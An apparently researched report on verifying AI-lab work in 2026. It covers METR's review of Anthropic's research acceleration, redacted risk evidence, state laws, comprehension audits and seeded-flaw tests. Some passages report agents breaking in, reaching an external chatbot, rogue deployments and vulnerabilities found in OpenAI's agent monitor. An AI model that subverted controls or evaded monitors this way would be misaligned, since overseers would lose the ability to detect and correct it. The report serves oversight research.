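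Independent evaluation raises c if the evaluators don't share the developer's assumptions. In the filter example, a fresh exam would expose the mistake whichever generation it came from. But independence isn't enough. The misconfigured cybersecurity tests came from an outside partner, and the error affected every model tested with them.

Better models and tools may also find mistakes that earlier ones missed. OpenAI's automated scan found errors in training runs that the company had already completed. EleutherAI found that Anthropic tended to find more misbehaviour when it re-tested a model with newer audits. Chen and colleagues showed that agents can make training data that reduces known faults in other models, so a company can pass on corrections by the same routes as errors.

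Whether these corrections outpace new errors depends partly on how quickly companies release models. A fault that takes a year to find may affect two generations if companies release a new generation every six months, but twelve if they release one every month. By the time developers find the fault, later models may have written code and data that depend on it, and removing the original fault won't remove everything it caused.

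EleutherAI suggests that companies reduce the uncertainty by keeping their old models, old audits and records of how they used the models, then running new audits on old models and old audits on new ones. A new audit of an old model would show how much the original audit had missed, which is an estimate of c. To estimate r, researchers would have to follow particular faults from one generation to the next, including through training data and graders.

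## What have outside examiners been able to confirm?

Most evidence about how AI companies use their own models comes from the companies. The outside group that has seen the most is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. In October and November 2026, METR published three reports on Anthropic. It backed the company's claims that its research has sped up and that its models posed little catastrophic risk, but criticized how Anthropic presented or justified them. None of the reports measured how often Anthropic's staff catch mistakes in their agents' work.

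Preparing for an outside examination can reveal problems. Anthropic's first search for break-ins by its models missed the one from January 2026. Staff found the overlooked transcripts while gathering material to share with METR, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The largest of the three projects ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts METR's team at the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, which comes to about half a year of one person's work. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, the computing power used for training, headcount and AI use.

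METR called this access unprecedented, but Anthropic could decline any request. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the team worked from records and interviews, and neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion.

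METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly for data analysis. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic during this period or earlier, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

### Twice as fast at what?

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3.

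The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale, so that people can compare models that took different tests. Indexes of this kind assume that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability, C, and the benchmark's difficulty, D:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

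Here, a is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A computer looks for the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores. If a is 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and models one, two and three units more capable should score about 73%, 88% and 95%. The index therefore counts a rise from 88% to 95% as as much progress as a rise from 50% to 73%.

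METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores on this scale rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was about twice the earlier one.

| Basis of the estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the same index | 1.1–2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, including redacted evidence | About 2 times |

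The 95% interval makes the main result look more certain than it is. Brinsa points out that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. Changing that assumption alone can produce estimates ranging from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

These assumptions matter most when models are close to a perfect score, as they increasingly are on Anthropic's benchmarks. In the formula above, a rise from 50% to 52% represents 0.08 units of capability, while a rise from 95% to 97% represents 0.53. A few mislabelled questions could therefore greatly change the apparent pace of progress.

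The estimate also depends on which models are included. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that including unreleased models raised it from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Mowshowitz argues that these models rule out a one-time jump with Claude Mythos Preview, with progress otherwise continuing at its old rate. The public models alone leave that possibility open, so they are weaker evidence of a lasting change.

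The lower figure of 1.4, from all developers' models, has at least two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which could make the 1.4 misleading. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports two further reasons METR gives that its estimate could be too high. Anthropic may have fitted its models to the benchmarks, and the company's progress before October 2025 was comparatively slow.

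All of this concerns tasks that a computer or a language model can grade, which agents are already best at. METR is uncertain how it relates to messier work. If progress has doubled on these tasks but not on ones that are harder to grade, such as judging whether a set of experiments shows that a model is safe, the amount of work models produce will grow faster than their ability to help people judge it.

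### How much of the speed-up is due to AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but says this figure is substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's contribution. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest cause, while another said colleagues used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try far more ideas.

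METR did confidently rule out one explanation for Anthropic's acceleration, that the company had simply begun to increase its training compute faster. It could do so only because it saw Anthropic's own figures. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, had considered the narrower question of whether unusually high compute explained that model's jump, in which case progress might later slow down again. It had to leave the question open because it found no reliable compute estimates for recent models.

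METR gave little weight to employees' estimates of how much AI sped up their work, because they came from informal Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji and little deliberation. On average, staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work in October. Even if they were right, people could work 12 times faster while the company's models improved only twice as fast, because the steps that AI doesn't speed up limit overall progress (Amdahl's law). For example, an experiment that takes minutes to write may still wait days for computing time.

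In July, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, applied several standard economic models to Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code as before. He assumed that each line was as good and as concise as it used to be. All the models implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Some of his colleagues disagreed with the assumptions and the conclusion. Kwa also disclosed that Claude had checked the mathematics but no other person had.

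### A factor of two, in public and in private

In August, Anthropic had published its own estimate in a risk report covering February to July 2026. The public version said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, which Brinsa describes as less definite. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

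METR worked out from the private report that, by one of the company's leading indicators, the acceleration was 1.97. If that figure was right, the public sentence was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2, but readers could equally have taken it to mean 1.3. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. It also judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press).

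The estimates are hard to compare because they use different baselines. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) explains that Anthropic was comparing the pace of its research with what it would be without AI, whereas METR's main estimate compares current progress with an earlier period. If the pace has doubled since then and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the old one, so AI would be speeding up research by a factor of about 1.7. The real factor would be somewhat higher, because Anthropic's researchers already had some help from AI in the earlier period. METR could therefore be right that progress has doubled even if AI alone has not quite doubled it.

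The number matters because Anthropic's safety policy includes an early-warning threshold for the automation of AI research. METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the assessment and the policy and went further, saying that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold appeared to have been crossed (quoted by Mowshowitz).

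Anthropic sets this threshold, measures itself against it and can revise it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for AI research among the policy changes since the previous report. A company may have good reasons to revise a threshold that was vague or hard to measure. But when the uncertainty ranges from 1.3 to 3, whether a company has passed a threshold near 2 depends largely on who makes the judgement. Outsiders could assess Anthropic's judgement only because METR had seen the private version.

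METR had found a similar problem with the previous risk report, from February. In a review published in May, METR (2026) agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Part of that evidence came from a survey of 16 employees, in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the report. It agreed because its own tests and the absence of public reports of the model automating any key field suggested that the model wasn't capable enough.

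METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the February report relied substantially on evidence outsiders could not see, including internal tests of research ability. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with Anthropic but did not assess whether the company was right to leave it out.

### Low risk, for a reason that may not last

In its August report, Anthropic also assessed the risk from misaligned models and raised its rating for high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the 186-page report. METR examined this section in Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

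METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher level of risk. METR also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based partly on examples that the company had kept out of the public version.

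A safety argument that depends on a model's limited capabilities weakens as those capabilities grow, and METR estimated two weeks later that the capabilities of Anthropic's models were growing at twice their old rate. As this continued, Anthropic would have to rely more on alignment training and monitoring, the parts of its case that METR trusted less.

This was a lighter review than the eleven-week assessment. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, so they could judge whether its argument was coherent but could not check most of the facts behind it. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions. METR changed none of its conclusions after seeing the company's comments.

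Anthropic's report also includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. Claude was commenting on whether models like itself can be trusted, so its approval is weak evidence on the point that METR doubted. Such a review could still identify gaps in the argument that the company's staff had overlooked.

### What readers cannot check

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the November assessment. METR could say that it had done so and whether the findings depended on what was missing. It reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that the team had found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists the main omissions:

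- key intermediate measures of progress
- estimates of algorithmic progress, meaning improvement that comes from better methods instead of more computing power
- details of the bottlenecks that might slow research down
- forecasts for future models

For example, METR could publish its conclusion that it saw no bottleneck likely to prevent further acceleration, but not the analysis behind it. A reader who suspects that computing power will soon become scarce can't check whether METR properly accounted for this. METR also says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so another careful reader might have drawn a different conclusion from it.

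According to METR, Anthropic wanted to remove confidential details that could help other companies develop AI faster. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees Anthropic's safety policy, gave the same reason and called the details commercially sensitive. McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made it harder to check METR's work.

This is a serious argument, particularly for anyone who thinks AI is already advancing too quickly. Publishing an improved training method to prove that research is speeding up would speed it up further. The argument seems weaker for forecasts and general descriptions of bottlenecks, from which a competitor could learn what to expect but much less about how to achieve it. Protecting trade secrets also benefits the company that decides what to redact, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the missing material had to stay secret.

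Cotra had argued for openness in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), written in a personal capacity. She argues that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. Readers may have to trust that examiners aren't lying, but they shouldn't have to trust the examiners' judgement on hard scientific questions. Published evidence would also let companies copy each other's safeguards, let scientists who don't profit from faster progress help set standards, and make it harder for a company to choose a lenient examiner.

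She accepts that some redaction is unavoidable, but METR's November assessment fell far short of this ideal. METR wrote that the public had to rely on its judgement more than it would like, and warned that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. An examiner that depends on companies for access has some reason to soften its criticism, even if its staff are honest. Mowshowitz favours getting around this by having Congress subpoena the full report and Anthropic's other evidence.

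### Access at other companies

Other developers have given METR access, mostly to study different questions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a one-month pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It examined the risk of "rogue deployments", in which agents operate inside a company without its knowledge or control. Apart from any exceptions the report notes, none of the four companies redacted anything important to the report's conclusions. So outside examination doesn't always require heavy redaction, although evidence about how to speed up research is probably more valuable to competitors than evidence about rogue deployments.

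At OpenAI, METR has investigated how agents behaved when they hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. It also spent three weeks with Redwood Research testing the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. Bot Mutiny reports that they found vulnerabilities in the system as it existed up to 21 July. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected the system in actual use, but METR has not verified this. METR has done similar testing at Anthropic.

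This kind of test produces firmer evidence than reading a company's report, because the testers can try to get past the monitor and see whether it detects them. But it covers only monitoring, and a perfect monitor could still let the faulty data filter through. METR's website features no assessment of research acceleration at any company other than Anthropic. Chan and Huamani report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said he supports giving independent evaluators access like an employee's, which Amodei also proposes.

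### What companies could disclose

Companies could also publish or report regular measurements, so that outsiders don't have to reconstruct what happened from interviews. Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics for AI research and its oversight, five of which are most directly relevant to verification.

| Metric | What it could show | Effort for the company |
|---|---|---|
| How researchers spend their time | Whether time saved by agents goes into checking | Feasible starting point |
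| Use of AI in high-stakes decisions | Whether agents are taking over approvals | Feasible starting point |
| Lists of what AI systems have permission to do | How much authority agents have | Feasible starting point |
| Incidents in which AI systems subvert controls | Whether agents work around their limits | Somewhat more |
| Retrospectives on how well oversight worked | Which defects got past review | Most |

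The last metric comes closest to measuring whether people can verify the work, but it also takes the most work to collect. If someone at the company discovered that the data filter had let exam answers through, the company would hold a retrospective to find out who had approved the filter, what they had looked at and why they had missed the leak. The metric can include only defects that somebody eventually finds.

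Chan and colleagues recommend reading the metrics together. It may be harmless for agents to take part in more high-stakes decisions as long as their work has few defects, but if defects are also rising, the company has a problem that it would not have found from either metric alone.

Companies could report much of this without giving secrets to competitors. They could share sensitive metrics only with auditors or selected officials. Governments could collect figures confidentially, for instance on control incidents or how companies use their computing power, and publish industry-wide totals. Outside groups could estimate staff numbers and computing use from public sources, and develop surveys and time-tracking software for companies to use.

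Chan and colleagues think a company can track relatively easily how its computing power is distributed. METR's dropped check at Anthropic concerned one part of this, the split between capabilities and safety. A company may not want an outsider to see a number even when it can easily produce it, so voluntary disclosure is likely to leave out some of the most useful figures.

### What state laws require

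California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from using their models internally and from a model getting around oversight. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of the risk from internal use. The law protects whistleblowers and requires companies to report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

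Companies can redact the documents they publish under SB 53 to protect trade secrets. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as they can without revealing those secrets, and keep the full text for five years. The summaries about internal use are exempt from California's public records law, so officials can learn more than the public can.

The law covers catastrophes, which it defines as single incidents that cause more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage. A company whose staff no longer understood their training code would have to report this only if the company linked the problem to the risk of such an incident.

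New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers, a trade publication, reported in November 2026 that the act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A first violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. The 72-hour deadline helps only once a developer has recognised an incident, and Anthropic took about seven months to find the earliest of its four break-ins.

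Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audits begin in 2028 and, unlike METR's examination of Anthropic, will not depend on the developer's invitation. But an auditor who checks only whether a company follows its own safety framework may never ask whether anyone there understands the agents' code.

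## How could a company show that its staff understand the work?

Anthropic and OpenAI both hold certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems. The auditors who award these certificates check that a company has certain management processes, but they don't check whether its staff understand what they are building. Bodkin and colleagues found no published scheme for frontier AI that makes further development depend on evidence of this understanding, so they designed one.

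In a comprehension audit, independent examiners question the people responsible for a piece of research, much as professors question a doctoral student about a thesis. If those people can't explain the work, the company stops releasing anything that depends on it until they can. Lin and colleagues had already argued for a minimum level of human understanding, tested without AI, but did not work out a procedure for AI companies. No company has tried comprehension audits yet, so any claim about how well they would work is a prediction.

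### From choosing the work to grading the answers

The auditors need as much expertise as the people they question. They would spend months inside the company, go through onboarding like that of new technical staff, and have access to code, internal documents and release plans. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) rank audits on four levels of assurance. They describe the first level as the best of current practice and recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Comprehension audits need the access that comes with the second level.

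An audit has five steps:

1. The auditors choose a contribution, meaning a piece of work that changes the company's products or beliefs. It could be a new dataset, a change to the training recipe, or an experiment and its conclusion, and it may include hundreds of pull requests or agent runs. They pick some contributions at random and others because the work is important, new or thinly reviewed.
2. They read the code, results and decision records and plan their questions without telling the team. At this point they can drop a contribution that seems low-risk or well understood, unless they picked it at random.
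3. They call a meeting at short notice, so that the team has no time to learn what it didn't know. If the meeting doesn't happen by the deadline, the work goes on hold until it does.
4. For up to about ninety minutes, the team explains what the work does, why they designed it that way, what it depends on and how it fails. They may use AI to find and display files, but not to analyse them or to answer. They must also say if they learned something only after they had approved the work.
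5. The auditors grade the answers and write a report. The team can ask for corrections, or appeal to a review board.

At least one person must have an adequate answer to each important question, but no one person has to answer them all. The required depth of understanding depends on the subject. If an expert has left the company, staff who keep building on that person's work get some time to learn it. Bodkin and colleagues suggest two months for important systems.

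| Tier | What it covers | What the team must show |
|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Design, how the code behaves, the process the team followed | Thorough answers to detailed questions |
| Familiarity | Main findings, analysis of the results | Good general knowledge and signs of due care |
| Limited | The model's internals and the root causes of its behaviour | No more than the field as a whole understands |

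A team passes if its answers are adequate in every area. It passes conditionally, with a deadline for improvement, if its gap is in a less important part of the work or comes from a colleague's departure. It fails if it has one critical gap or a pattern of weak answers about something important.

After a failed audit, the team pauses development of the contribution, and the company pauses the release of every system that depends on it, even for internal use. An executive is responsible for fixing the problem, and the restrictions stay in force during an appeal. If a unit fails repeatedly, it loses its authority to release anything, and the company withdraws the affected releases. These consequences could be very expensive, because a model depends on many contributions and a failed audit of one data filter could delay the whole model.

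### Two fictional audits

Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the grading with two invented cases, which Claude Fable drafted and they edited. In the first, a team of five had built a program that trained versions of a model with different settings, scored them and sent the best one to a queue that other teams used. Agents wrote about 70% of the code. All the automated tests passed and someone reviewed every pull request, but the team's output had tripled while reviewers' comments per line had fallen, so the auditors chose this program to audit.

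The team's lead describes the design well. The score combines a model's accuracy, its results on older tests and a safety score into a single number, so the program can pick a winner automatically. An auditor then asks what happens to a training run that stops early. The lead replies that the program leaves it out of the ranking.

The auditor asks to see where the code does this. A colleague looks and finds that the program keeps incomplete runs and replaces each missing result with the median of the completed runs. A version that crashed before its safety test would therefore get a typical safety score without taking the test, and could be selected. Nobody in the meeting knows whether this has ever happened.

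The team understands the design but not how the code behaves, so it fails the audit. Before the program can send models to the queue again, the team has to find out whether any unfinished run was chosen, correct the code and show the auditors that it understands the code. The auditors found the gap by asking a follow-up question. A fixed questionnaire would probably have missed it, because the lead described the design accurately.

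In the second case, a team passes even though its analysis is flawed. An engineer saw a benchmark score swing by six points, ran the test again with a new random seed on another machine, got a normal result and finished the report. The engineer can list three possible causes but doesn't know which is right, and admits they can't justify leaving out the first result. The auditors recommend more rigour but pass the team, because the engineer understands what was done and what remains uncertain. Bodkin and colleagues want to keep errors of judgement separate from failures of understanding, partly so that teams have no reason to hide problems.

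By this standard, the lead who approved the faulty data filter might pass too. If an auditor asked whether the training text could contain answers to the engineering exam, a lead who saw the problem at once and could reason about it would count as understanding the work, despite having reached the wrong conclusion. The audit would still have exposed the leak, but only because the auditor thought to ask. The tiers also require less knowledge of how a team analysed its results than of how its code behaves, and the filter's code had no bug, so a company could pass every audit and still rely on wrong results.

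### How many audits are enough?

Auditors can examine only a small part of a company's research, so they have to draw conclusions from a sample. Suppose a share f of all contributions would fail. A contribution picked at random passes with probability 1 − f, and n contributions picked independently all pass with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The probability D of seeing at least one failure is therefore:

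D = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Solving for n gives the number of audits needed, rounded up:

n = ln(1 − D) / ln(1 − f)

If 10% of contributions would fail an audit, the auditors need 22 audits for a 90% chance of seeing at least one failure (ln 0.1 / ln 0.9 ≈ 21.9).

| Share that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of seeing a failure | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
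| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

If only 1% of teams would fail an audit, it takes 230 random audits to have a 90% chance of finding one that fails. Random audits are therefore suited to detecting a widespread loss of understanding. To find a single team that has lost track of its work, auditors need warning signs, such as transcripts in which people ask their agents few questions or barely look at the output.

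The formula also assumes that auditors recognise every failure. If they recognise only half, a true rate of 10% looks like 5%, and they need 45 audits instead of 22. Even after 22 random audits without a failure, the auditors can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 13%.

Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot of 22 audits at a frontier company. Two external auditors would spend about two weeks learning how the company works and then conduct roughly two audits a week, for a total of about three months of full-time work. The pilot would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the staff's, not counting the company's work to onboard the auditors and give them access. The staff estimate assumes that four people attend each ninety-minute meeting. The pilot would average about seven staff hours per audit, which is little for the company, and about 45 auditor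 hours, which is a lot for a profession that barely exists.

A failed audit in the pilot would not stop any work. The auditors would grade separately, and Bodkin and colleagues would want them to agree at least 90% of the time. They acknowledge that if the auditors found no gaps, nobody could tell whether the staff understood everything or the questions were too easy. The auditors could check by examining a few people on projects they had never worked on. If those people also passed, the questions would be too easy.

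### Could a company get around the audits?

The most obvious way for an engineer to cheat, given a day's warning, is to ask an agent for a briefing and memorise it. To guard against this, Bodkin and colleagues rely on short notice, follow-up questions and records from the time of the approval, since the audit is about what people understood then. They don't specify how much notice to give, and this will be hard to decide because the right people may be on holiday or in the middle of an urgent repair.

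Audits should encourage engineers to study their agents' work before they hear of any audit. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more carefully and were less prone to automation bias. If audits had the same effect, much of their benefit would come from engineers checking more carefully the work that no auditor ever examined.

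Auditors' dependence on the company is a harder problem. METR, for example, relied on voluntary access. Internal auditors may also be pressured not to delay a release, and external ones may need the company's fees. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and the industry. They also want standard contract terms, so that companies can't seek out a lenient auditor, and an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation.

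These safeguards would be weaker in a market with only a few frontier companies, where losing one client could ruin an auditor. Bodkin and colleagues suggest mandatory audits in which the company doesn't choose its auditor. This addresses the conflict of interest more directly, but it doesn't produce more auditors. Auditors must know the work well enough to question staff without relying on AI, and they would come from the same small group of experts whose skills delegation may be eroding.

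Audits might also turn engineers into scapegoats. In 2019 Elish described a "moral crumple zone", in which people take the blame for a system they could not control. An engineer would be in this position if their manager demanded more output than anyone could follow and they then failed an audit. The proposal makes the whole team responsible and bars the company from punishing anyone for a failure. But colleagues will still know whose answers delayed the release, and a manager can hold the delay against someone without writing it down. Audits could also help engineers by giving them a good reason to refuse to delegate more than they can understand.

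Competition would constantly push companies to weaken the standard. A company whose rival has just released a better model will be tempted to lengthen the notice or to turn failures into conditional passes. Bodkin and colleagues reply that companies have their own reasons to avoid losing track of their systems. They also cite the leading companies' support for giving evaluators employee-like access, though neither Anthropic's commitment nor OpenAI's includes testing what staff understand. These points are only modestly reassuring, because a delayed release harms a company immediately, while a loss of understanding may take years to do damage. Bodkin and colleagues consider a legal requirement on all competitors the strongest protection.

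A last objection is that nobody can fully explain why a neural network behaves as it does. The limited tier mostly meets this objection, because a researcher should know which pages a filter keeps, how the team tested it and how that test could mislead, but doesn't have to know why the filter makes a model better. However, the tier's standard is based on what the industry understands, so this part of it would fall if every company's knowledge of model behaviour declined.

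### Planting flaws to see who finds them

A comprehension audit tests what people can explain, but not whether they catch mistakes. Pistillo and colleagues propose testing that by planting flaws among the agents' ordinary work and measuring the share that gets past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. A planted flaw might be a code change with a backdoor, a hidden way around a system's controls.

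Apollo Research has tested automated reviewers at Anthropic and OpenAI by inserting failures into real agent transcripts. Nobody has published a similar test of the people who act on what these reviewers flag. Anthropic acknowledges that it did not extensively evaluate its human review step, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work.

Suppose a company plants 100 flaws and its monitors flag 70 of them. People notice six of the other 30 in ordinary code review, so 24 go undetected. If people read only half of the flagged cases, another 35 flaws have flags that nobody has read. The miss rate is 24% if a flag alone counts as detection and 59% if a person has to see the flaw. Pistillo and colleagues' definition allows both readings, and the choice could matter a great deal at a company where people read about one in 2,000 flagged transcripts.

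This test would also let a company estimate the share of defects it catches. In the earlier model, inherited defects level off if the company catches 40% of defects but keep growing if it catches 30%. With 100 planted flaws, an estimate in this range has a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way, which is too wide to tell 30% from 40%. With 1,000 flaws, the margin shrinks to about three points.

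The estimate applies only to the kinds of flaw someone thought to plant. A company could plant a flaw like the data filter's, for example by copying exam questions into the training text and checking whether the team notices before it reports a higher score. Pistillo and colleagues add that such tests probably make detection look better than it is, because people behave differently when they suspect a test.

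Planting flaws is also risky. Someone has to keep a list of them and remove each one before it does harm, because an attacker could exploit a forgotten backdoor like any other. If agents merge changes around the clock, other code may depend on a planted flaw within hours.

### How quickly people respond

Pistillo and colleagues' other measure of review, time-to-review-and-patch, is the time from an agent's action until a person has dealt with the problem. They divide it into three delays: from the action to the monitor's flag, from the flag to the start of human review, and from the start of review to the fix.

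OpenAI disclosed how quickly it detected, reviewed and stopped an incident in which an agent found a way to reach an external chatbot. Its monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began to review it three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the run two and a half hours after that. Nearly 90% of the total, about two hours and 48 minutes, came after the review began, so hiring more people to watch for flags would hardly have shortened it.

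This measure can also show when reviewers are overwhelmed. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags at a company whose staff review about 50 a week. At that rate, the review would take almost two years. Reviewers would presumably work faster in an emergency, but nobody knows by how much. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report separately the flags that agents resolve by themselves, because a company could otherwise shorten its average by handing more of the review to AI.

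A short response time is a good sign only if the reviews are careful, because the quickest way to clear a flag is to dismiss it. Response time also covers only what monitors flag, so a company needs the seeded-flaw test as well.

### Airports, laboratories and nuclear plants

US airports have used planted threats for years. *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes how the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) projects fictional guns and explosives onto X-ray images of passengers' bags. Screeners who identify too few of them in a month must take extra training. In a separate programme, testers try to carry prohibited items through checkpoints about 6,500 times a year. A screener who misses one must stop doing that task at once and complete more training before returning to it.

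The TSA's experience also shows how such tests can fail. The software didn't work with some new X-ray machines, so airports went without the fictional images for long periods. In 2013 nearly 14% of airports reported no results, and GAO found that the TSA had no process to check that every airport had reported. In 2015 the TSA concluded that earlier pass rates from its covert tests were unreliable and probably too high, and hired a contractor to validate them. An AI company that tested its own reviewers would need a similar outside check.

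Two years later, the TSA analysed several months of results from the projected images. It concluded that the images kept screeners vigilant but were little help in designing training, because the system inserts threats at random. A company that wants to know what its reviewers need to learn would therefore have to choose which flaws to insert with that purpose in mind.

Pistillo and colleagues describe a slightly different test, which US rules require of clinical laboratories. The laboratories must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside those of real patients, or face sanctions. An AI company could do the same with whole experiments. One team would carefully establish an answer, and a second team and its agents would then work on the same question without knowing it. This could reveal mistakes that nobody would have thought to plant, but each test would take at least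 as much work as doing the experiment twice.

The rules for US nuclear reactor operators do more to maintain skill. *Part 55—Operators' Licenses* of the Code of Federal Regulations requires each operator to hold a personal licence, which they get by passing a written examination and a practical operating test. Someone who fails can reapply after two months, after six months if they fail again, and after two years for each later failure. The plant may write and grade the written examination, but the regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), has to approve it. Under grading rules that the NRC introduced in 2022, applicants fail the simulator test for more than one critical deficiency. A comprehension audit would be stricter, since one critical gap is enough to fail.

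A licence alone doesn't allow someone to keep operating a reactor. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Subpart F—Licenses* sets several further conditions:

- Operators at power reactors must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter. Those who fall short need 40 hours under supervision before they can resume.
- They must pass an operating test every year and a written examination in each retraining programme, which can last no more than two years.
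- They must regularly practise specific tasks, including manual control and the response to a loss of coolant or power. They can use a simulator for tasks they don't perform at the plant.

Operators who spend most of their time watching automatic systems therefore still have to practise for emergencies. An AI company could build something like a simulator from its own records. It could save the system's state from an incident, such as the upgrade that crashed tens of thousands of training jobs, and have engineers look for the cause without AI.

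Licensing is easier for reactors than for AI research because each licence covers one plant, which changes slowly and works by well-understood principles. A frontier company's codebase may change substantially from one quarter to the next, so a written exam would soon be out of date. Practice in debugging and in spotting misleading experiments would probably stay relevant longer than knowledge of any one system.

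### Measuring skill and keeping it

A company would probably need more than one of these methods to learn whether its staff can still verify the work, because the methods test different abilities.

| Method | What it would reveal | Main cost | Effect on expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension audit | Whether a team can explain its work | About 45 auditor hours and seven staff hours each | Mostly measures it, but may encourage people to study their agents' work |
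| Seeded flaws | What share of planted mistakes people and monitors miss | Creating, tracking and removing the flaws | Gives reviewers practice if they learn what they missed |
| Time to review and patch | How fast people deal with flagged behaviour | Low, if systems already record the times | Only measures capacity |
| Licensing with required practice | Whether a person can do the work unaided | Examinations and regular working time | Preserves it directly |

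Required practice takes the most staff time. Seven shifts a quarter is about a tenth of a full-time employee's working days, or roughly one day a fortnight without AI. Reactor operators work those shifts as part of their job, but engineers at an AI company would be doing by hand what agents could do faster. A company could tie the practice to authority by letting only people who had recently debugged training code themselves approve changes to it. Nobody knows how much practice AI researchers would need, so the reactor rules are at best a starting point.

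The company would also have to protect time for practice and careful review. TSA staff at eight of the ten airports that GAO contacted found it hard to complete required training because they didn't have enough people to train and run the checkpoints at the same time. The largest airports scheduled much of the training for quiet travel seasons. AI companies racing each other have no quiet season, so these hours would be among the first things they cut. A company could at least track how researchers spend their time to see whether they still get those hours.

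## Which decisions should stay with people, and do delays help?

AI companies can protect time for checking by slowing down, or by keeping some decisions for people, who can refuse to go ahead until someone has done the checks. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both slowed some of their work, and people at both companies still approve the biggest steps, but neither has promised much about the future.

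### Who decides now

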